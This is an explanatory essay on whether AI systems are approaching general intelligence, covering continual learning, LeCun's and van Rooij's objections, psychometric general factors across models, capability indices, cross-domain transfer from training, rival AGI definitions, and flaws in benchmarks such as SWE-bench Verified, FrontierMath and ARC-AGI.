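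Some results point the other way. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model controlled a two-armed robot on wheels that put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. The robot did better as the number of homes in the training data rose, and with about a hundred it performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves. We would expect this if missing data were the obstacle. But the company also said that the robot often made mistakes. With its wheels and simple grippers, it could not climb stairs or be trusted to lift a patient.

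Moravec's paradox still describes robots fairly well. It describes AI in general less well than it did in 1988, because machines can now recognise faces, follow speech and hold conversations, all of which small children do without effort.

### Learning after training ends

A child who gets a door handle wrong on Monday will probably get it right on Tuesday, but a language model normally can't learn like this. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, during training, then freeze them and give everybody the same copy. The model seems to remember a conversation because the software feeds the earlier text back to it with each new message. Brooks calls this a "token buffer". Once that text is gone, the model is the same as it was before the conversation.

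In 2023, for example, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat the program KataGo in 14 out of 15 games with a trick that another computer program had discovered. A human professional would have become suspicious after two or three losses, but KataGo's weights stayed the same throughout, so the trick kept working.

It is hard to keep teaching a neural network new things because new learning tends to damage old learning. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it largely lost the ability to add one. The same weights store many different things, so adjusting them to fit new examples can spoil what the network learned from old ones.

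One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is to protect the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017) by having the network minimise a sum of roughly this form:

error on the new task + λ × Σ importance of each weight × (its new value − its old value)²

A large λ makes important weights hard to change, so the network learns a new task mostly by changing the others. This let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, though it did not perform as well as separate networks trained on one game each. Some trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones is unavoidable, since a network that protects all its weights can't learn anything new.

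Developers of language models have mostly worked around the problem by giving the model a longer stretch of text to work with, or by letting it write notes to a file and search them later. This may be enough for a lot of office work. It is less useful for skills, just as reading instructions is not enough to learn to ride a bicycle. Developers also have a good reason to keep a model's weights fixed after release, because a model that changes may no longer behave as it did when they tested it.

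Brooks admits that he was too optimistic in expecting a talking machine with long-term context to be in use by 2025. He now thinks such a machine will need some form of memory for events and probably continuous updating. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning, hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, because few-shot learning is some progress on generalization, even if the model does not retain each new task afterwards.

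### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, raises several items on that list. He objects to training a machine mainly to predict text, not to deep learning itself. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed instead building systems around a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the system's possible actions. The system could then plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. The model would predict a summary of the next scene and ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

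He has supported this with a calculation about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

whereas a large language model of 2024 had trained on perhaps 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, or about a fiftieth as much. He concluded that text alone is too thin a source for learning how the world works. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is the same as in the second before, and people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

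LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and n at 1,000, that is only about 37%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that these errors can't be corrected. Models that check their work can detect and correct mistakes, and they now write correct proofs much longer than 1,000 tokens.

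The strongest reply to LeCun is one of his own examples. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that if you push a table, an object on it obviously moves too, and that no text explains this. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could answer the question correctly. He had underestimated how much people unintentionally describe the physical world in writing, and he may be doing so again. Current systems also train on images and practise on problems with checkable answers, so an argument against pure text prediction no longer fits them very well.

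His case is strongest for the tasks that robots do worst. For example, it is much easier to say that a cup will move with the table than to catch the cup. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean human-level AI is far away, because he is trying to build it with a different method.

### A claimed proof that learning from data will fail

No new design would help if van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, are correct. They claim to prove that learning human-like thought from data is computationally intractable whatever method anyone uses. (Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call AGI mathematically impossible on the separate ground that no model can capture systems as complex as people.)

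The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person, and it makes the job look easy. Thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. Dr Ingenia can collect endless samples of situations paired with what people do in them, free of error and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The program has to fit within some limit on memory. It need only pick a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and Dr Ingenia need only have a modest probability of finding it. (If n is the length of the description of a situation, neither the margin nor the probability may shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.)

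According to the theorem, even this is intractable, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the standard but unproven assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

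Van Rooij and colleagues derive their result from a different problem. It involves a supply of examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling these cases apart is intractable. But a fast version of Dr Ingenia's learning method could do it. Someone could run the method on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and see whether the best one did better than chance. So no fast method of that kind can exist.

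Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Dr Ingenia was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in the other problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on those examples. The proof rules out a method that can learn every such pattern, and computer scientists already knew that no such method exists.

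He showed the consequence by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. They would also show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

Learning works in such cases because the method suits the structure of the data. Researchers call a method's built-in preference for some patterns over others its inductive bias. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias suited to natural images. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour, but a proof of impossibility would have to show that none does.

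Two papers show how much the choice of examples matters. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a simplified version of the network behind language models learns a reasoning task if its training includes some easy cases, but barely changes without them, even after exponentially long training. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) argues that proving theorems can look intractable on the hardest cases but much easier on problems that reuse familiar definitions and patterns of proof.

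Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty, since real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by demanding success on data that no human would produce. He also considers repairing the argument by supposing that people can carry out any algorithm, in which case their behaviour might include the unlearnable kind, such as the output of a secret code. But people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. Including these written steps in the training data makes the learning easier, and hiding them makes the problem artificial.

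Another difficulty is that the theorem is about behaving like a person. A machine could cure diseases and run a company while behaving quite unlike a person, and most people would still call it generally intelligent. "General" also can't mean good at every possible mixture of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that an agent's guaranteed score over all mixtures is its score on its worst task, so anyone who claims or denies general ability has to say which tasks they mean.

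Van Rooij and colleagues take AI systems' mistakes as confirmation of their theorem, and write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Little evidence could count against a view held that firmly. Their objection to people who call AGI inevitable is stronger, because those people would need to show that somebody has a method that is certain to find AGI in a realistic time. Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists, and he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

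## Do AI systems now have one general ability or many separate skills?

Nobody has proved whether machines can reach general intelligence by learning from data, but language models already do many different things, and a new model usually beats its predecessor at most of them, including mathematics, programming and law exams. If one underlying ability produces all these gains, a model's gold medal in mathematics is evidence that it is also good at law, and that its successors will be good at tasks nobody has tried on them yet. If developers trained each skill separately, the medal is mostly evidence about mathematics.

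Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on other, dissimilar tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together in exact proportion.

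### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a way of finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for a whole table of correlations. Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and algebra, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. That makes 4 units of variance in all. The statistician then looks for the weighted total of the four scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. In this case it is the plain total, and it captures

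1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 units

or 62.5%. Three further factors capture 12.5% each, so one general ability is a fair summary of these people.

Now suppose that vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8, and so do arithmetic and algebra, but a verbal test and a numerical one correlate at only 0.2. The total still captures 55% of the variance. But the difference between people's verbal and numerical scores captures another 35%, and it would be misleading to describe these people with one number. A large first factor is therefore weak evidence of a single ability unless the second factor is small. (Strictly, this calculation is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, so its percentages come out somewhat different.)

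In people, the largest factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. Psychologists call it *g*, and they still disagree about what causes it. Spearman thought of it as a sort of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that two tests would correlate whenever they drew on some of the same ones. On his account, *g* is a useful summary, like a price index, but doesn't measure any single thing in the head.

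### Models as test-takers

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat each model as a person who has taken a set of benchmarks. Early results seemed to conflict. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and concluded that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic". Ilić and Gignac found one general factor. More recent work mostly agrees with them, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

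| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (three factors together, 82%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 (parts of one benchmark) | 72% (of the variance the tests share) |

The first two studies disagree less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues chose a method that divides the variance among several factors, and with only 29 models their three-factor account fitted the data rather poorly. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, higher than the human figure. By the arithmetic used for the four tests above, a simple total of the 27 scores would have captured 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.6, of the 27 units. That is 58%, more than *g* usually explains in people. The *ADELE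 technical blog* instead attributes the conflict to both groups using too narrow a range of tests to uncover the structure of a model's abilities.

That complaint applies to the later studies too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its 75% figure partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If somebody tests athletes only on the 100, 200 and 400 metres, one factor will explain nearly all the variation in their results, but it won't help much in predicting whether they can swim. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a main factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, but finds up to three factors larger than random data would produce.

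### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, assumes a single ability for a practical reason, which is to put every model on one scale. No single benchmark can compare old and new models, because old models score zero on new tests and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks.

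Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Every model has an ability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, a model with an ability of 140 should score about 27% and one with an ability of 160 about 73%. With a steeper slope, the same twenty-point difference in ability would produce a larger difference in scores.

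Nobody can observe C or D directly. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. This is enough because some models were tested on both an older benchmark and a newer one, and their results show how much harder the newer one is.

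The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more able than GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also questions whether equal steps on the scale reflect equal gains in ability. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

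The index assumes a single ability, so its existence is no evidence for one. But the formula could have fitted badly, and it fitted fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of the errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

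### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component of the data behind the index captured about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claudes, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

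The post then describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. The contingent world is like a school that hires better teachers in every subject. Marks in French and chemistry rise together, even though the French lessons don't teach any chemistry.

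Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic put a lot of effort into programming and its models did not become outstanding at advanced mathematics as a result. According to the post, stronger evidence is that developers are spending heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general ability were enough for those industries. But even this is uncertain, because the specialised material might also improve the models in other areas.

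### Size, age and blind spots

Other causes could also make scores rise together. Kearns argued that the main factor largely reflects a model's size, meaning how many adjustable numbers it contains. Allowing for size lowered the average correlation among the 19 tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about what psychologists find in people. Kearns also reported that a statistical model that includes size replaces the dominant factor with two, which explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance. However, almost the same two factors appeared when Kearns left size out and changed only the curve that relates ability to score, so the split seems to come from the choice of curve rather than from size.

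If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, then size is a shared cause of their improvement across tasks. A developer who builds a bigger model can expect gains on tasks that nobody trained it for, which is what people who believe in one general ability would predict. The case for a general ability would be weaker if performance on different tasks were correlated only because developers chose to work on the same list of targets.

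Release dates are a related difficulty. Models from 2019 are bad at everything and models from 2025 are good at most things, so any two benchmarks will agree about them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, but warned that a wide range of dates inflates such figures. Krakauer dealt with this by subtracting the general trend over time, to see whether a model that was unusually good for its date at one test was also unusually good at the others. It usually was. The main factor fell from 90% of the variance to 77%. (The "fall of G" in Krakauer's title is less secure. The share fell to 64% among models released since September 2024, but there were only four of them, and Krakauer says that this is too few to confirm a second factor.)

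Even a real common factor among models may not be the same as the human one. Ilić and Gignac themselves suggested that it might reflect achievement, the knowledge and practised skill that people get from schooling, rather than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The factor also describes how models differ from each other, not how far they are from people. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test can't correlate with anything and drops out of the analysis. A study of language models could therefore find one factor that explains 90% of the variance without measuring any ability that all of them lack, such as climbing stairs or remembering last week's conversation.

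### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

The correlations support some predictions. If a new model of the usual sort does very well on several benchmarks, it will probably do well on the next one. But they don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on one subject and neglected the rest, and someone would have to train such a model to find out.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models, which anyone can download, and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using reinforcement learning for some and supervised fine-tuning for others. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.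 In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here produced by a larger model.

Training on the same mathematics problems made the model either more capable or more lopsided, depending on the method. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. Imitating detailed solutions helped with the science almost as much, but the programming score fell to 21.9%, and the score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Some of the gain may be superficial, because the starting model had not yet learned to answer questions in an orderly way, and any training that taught it to would have raised its scores.

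Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, got less encouraging results. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task the models had practised and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. They also trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. The researchers think the benefit carries over between tasks that need similar reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, where each step follows strictly from the one before.

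Other experiments also show transfer, but their results differ on which skills benefit. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematical training made models better at puzzles and often worse at programming, which is hard to reconcile with Hu's result. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models that practised games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though they learned little about the games.

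Almost any kind of training seems to improve a model's mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes a small model that gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. For the most part, its logic and puzzle scores improved only when it trained on logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar contrast and offers an explanation. Models' original training text contains a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, and much less about the other subjects, so later training of any kind can bring out what models already learned about those three. If this is right, some of the apparent spread of a general skill is models becoming able to use knowledge they already had.

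These experiments used open models that are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and bigger models may generalise better. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies don't usually disclose what their best models were trained on. For now, a breakthrough in mathematics is reasonable evidence that AI will also improve at programming, but rather poor evidence that it will improve at medicine or law. The truth seems to lie somewhere between the deep world and the contingent one. Even in the contingent world, a company with enough money might build very capable machines by adding skills one by one, but it would have to pay for each skill, and progress would depend on continued funding.

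### Has AGI arrived?

A common factor among test scores is different from AGI, although some people define AGI by it. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed that researchers should recognise AGI by positive correlations among test scores, since that is what "general intelligence" means in psychology. People have general intelligence at every level of ability, so on this view AI systems could have it even if their ability were low. Krakauer accepts that, "in strictly psychometric terms", AI models already exhibit it. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't cover how much AI systems can do, which is what most people want to know.

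*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as a system that can think at least as well as an educated adult across as wide a range of subjects. It scores systems on ten components of human ability taken from the psychological literature, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

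The total depends on the choice to add up the component scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores on other components. If the lowest component set the score instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0% without any change to either model.

Other definitions lead to different conclusions. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by breadth and depth of ability, and placed ChatGPT on the lowest general level, "emerging AGI". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still fail that test if it needed constant supervision. *Definitional alignment before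 capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, makes a similar point. It credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing their list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can claim success by picking the tests a system happens to pass. But their definition does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions or act independently.

When OpenAI proclaimed the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra, Marcus disputed that the model was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, had just published very high scores for Astra, but it said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. This was sensible, because failing puzzles that most people can solve shows that a system lacks something people have, but a system that solves them might still lack something else.

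Part of the disagreement is over what counts as general intelligence, and people who use different definitions can both be right. Someone who counts breadth of knowledge and skill in conversation could reasonably have said some time ago that AI had it, while someone who requires an AI to learn a job and then do it reliably without help has good reason to say it doesn't, because models retain little after training and perform unevenly. The rest of the disagreement is factual, so OpenAI and Marcus could find out whether Astra can keep a company's accounts for a year, or remember what a colleague taught it nine months earlier, without first agreeing on a definition.

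## What does a high benchmark score show?

Developers mostly report benchmark scores because testing a system on real work, such as keeping a company's accounts for a year, would be slow and expensive. A score shows that a system, set up in a particular way, gave answers that a marking scheme accepted. People usually want to conclude more than that, such as that the system can do tasks like those in the benchmark, or even that it has the general ability a person would need to do them. Mistakes can occur at any step between the answers and the conclusion.

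### From answers to abilities

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A set of puzzles is not obviously connected with "reasoning" in the way that a bathroom scale is with weight, so whoever wrote the puzzles has to argue for the connection.

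*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for some ability. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and an answer has to match the correct one exactly. A model can reason well and still fail a problem because it misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake. It can also succeed by remembering the answer, and when other researchers wrote new problems of the same type, scores fell significantly. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they ask for more care when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

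"Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks" reports a search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, in which 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and about 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than the tests in company announcements.

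About 81% of the benchmarks marked at least some answers by exact match. This affects which tasks become benchmarks, because a computer can check a number instantly, whereas an expert might need a day to judge a research proposal. Tasks with short, checkable answers are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so models are likely to be best at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even when every developer is honest. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks that designers of new reasoning tests will have to give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, quick to do, easy to grade, and easier for human experts than for machines.

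### Has the model seen the questions?

Language models train on much of what people have put online, which can include test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had already encountered these flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On this version Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder, but Sol's score also fell relative to Astra's, from about four-fifths of it to about one-seventh.

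One precaution is to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI does this with most of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. However, OpenAI paid for the collection and has exclusive access to many of the problems, including 28 of the 48 unpublished ones in the original Tier 4, the hardest section. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of the pattern cheating would produce. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no sign of cheating, but a moderate amount could go undetected with so few problems.

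Developers can also train towards a test without seeing its questions. The scores then exaggerate what the model can do, just as exam results exaggerate how much pupils know when their school drills them on past papers. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen gradually, because researchers working on a popular benchmark keep whichever techniques raise the score.

### When the marking is wrong

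SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of programming. It contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One problem came from a repair that had fixed three faults in a mathematics program. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

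The auditors chose problems that o3 had trouble with, so the other 362 probably have fewer flaws. Even so, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems were flawed, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a perfect programmer could score only about 84%, and a model that scored much higher must have seen the solutions or guessed what the tests required.

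OpenAI had also found contamination in the benchmark and encouraged everyone to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks there are broken.

FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the new edition released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

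For the old Tier 4, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 2% for Grok 4 in July 2025 and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. For the new Tier 4, OpenAI reports 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for Astra. The new version has a better answer key, so a trend line through all these scores would not measure model improvement alone.

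GPT-5.5 took both versions, so its scores give some idea of how much the answer key mattered. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts them at about 35% before the correction and about 72.5% after it, and says the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The corrections probably don't explain the whole jump. A score of 35% means about 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. If GPT-5.5 kept all 17 and also got the 12 corrected problems right, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. The rest could be due to chance or to a change in how Epoch AI ran the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

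With so few problems, small gaps between models mean little. The usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n problems is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are two problems apart, or about 5 percentage points, which is too small a difference to conclude from this test that one is better at mathematics.

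### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had a more basic objection to benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a particular task with enough training data, or by building in enough knowledge, so a skilled system need not be an intelligent one. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula is long, but its core is roughly

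intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new situations a system learns to handle / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. Suppose two people speak Spanish equally well, one after fifty lessons and the other after five hundred. The first seems to have more talent for languages. If that person grew up speaking Italian, though, the difference is less impressive, because some of the work was already done.

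Chollet made a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. Coloured blocks might fall to the bottom, or everything might vanish except the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Each task has a different rule. The tasks need only what small children know about objects, counting and simple geometry, so vocabulary and general knowledge don't help.

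### From grids to games

Progress on the test was slow for several years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks. A contest in 2024 raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. Because o3 would have exceeded the contest's strict limits on computing, its scores did not strictly contradict the report. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice tasks, which is their intended use, so the model was well prepared for the test.

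*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder set of grids, many of which combine several rules or need a rule that changes with the context. The winner of that year's contest, among 1,455 teams, scored 24.03%. Commercial models did better, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a task, with extra software from Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers.

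ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games that come without instructions. The player must press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities that the earlier versions did not test. The score partly depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people, so trying actions at random earns little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that no leading model reached 1%.

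| Version | Average person | Early scores | Scores by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 64% | about 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | roughly 60% | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | about 48% (OpenAI's estimate, public games) | below 1% (leading models at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

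The averages for people may seem low for a series its makers call "easy for humans". When the ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people have solved each game, and the same is true of the grids in the second version. The 48% figure comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in a low figure for people, although it worked from the foundation's own records.

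The designers want tasks that are "hard for AI", so they look for whatever current models do worst. A near-zero score at launch shows that they found a real weakness, but it is a poor measure of how far the models are from human ability overall.

### Two scores for the same model

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for it. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the record of the game when it gets too long.

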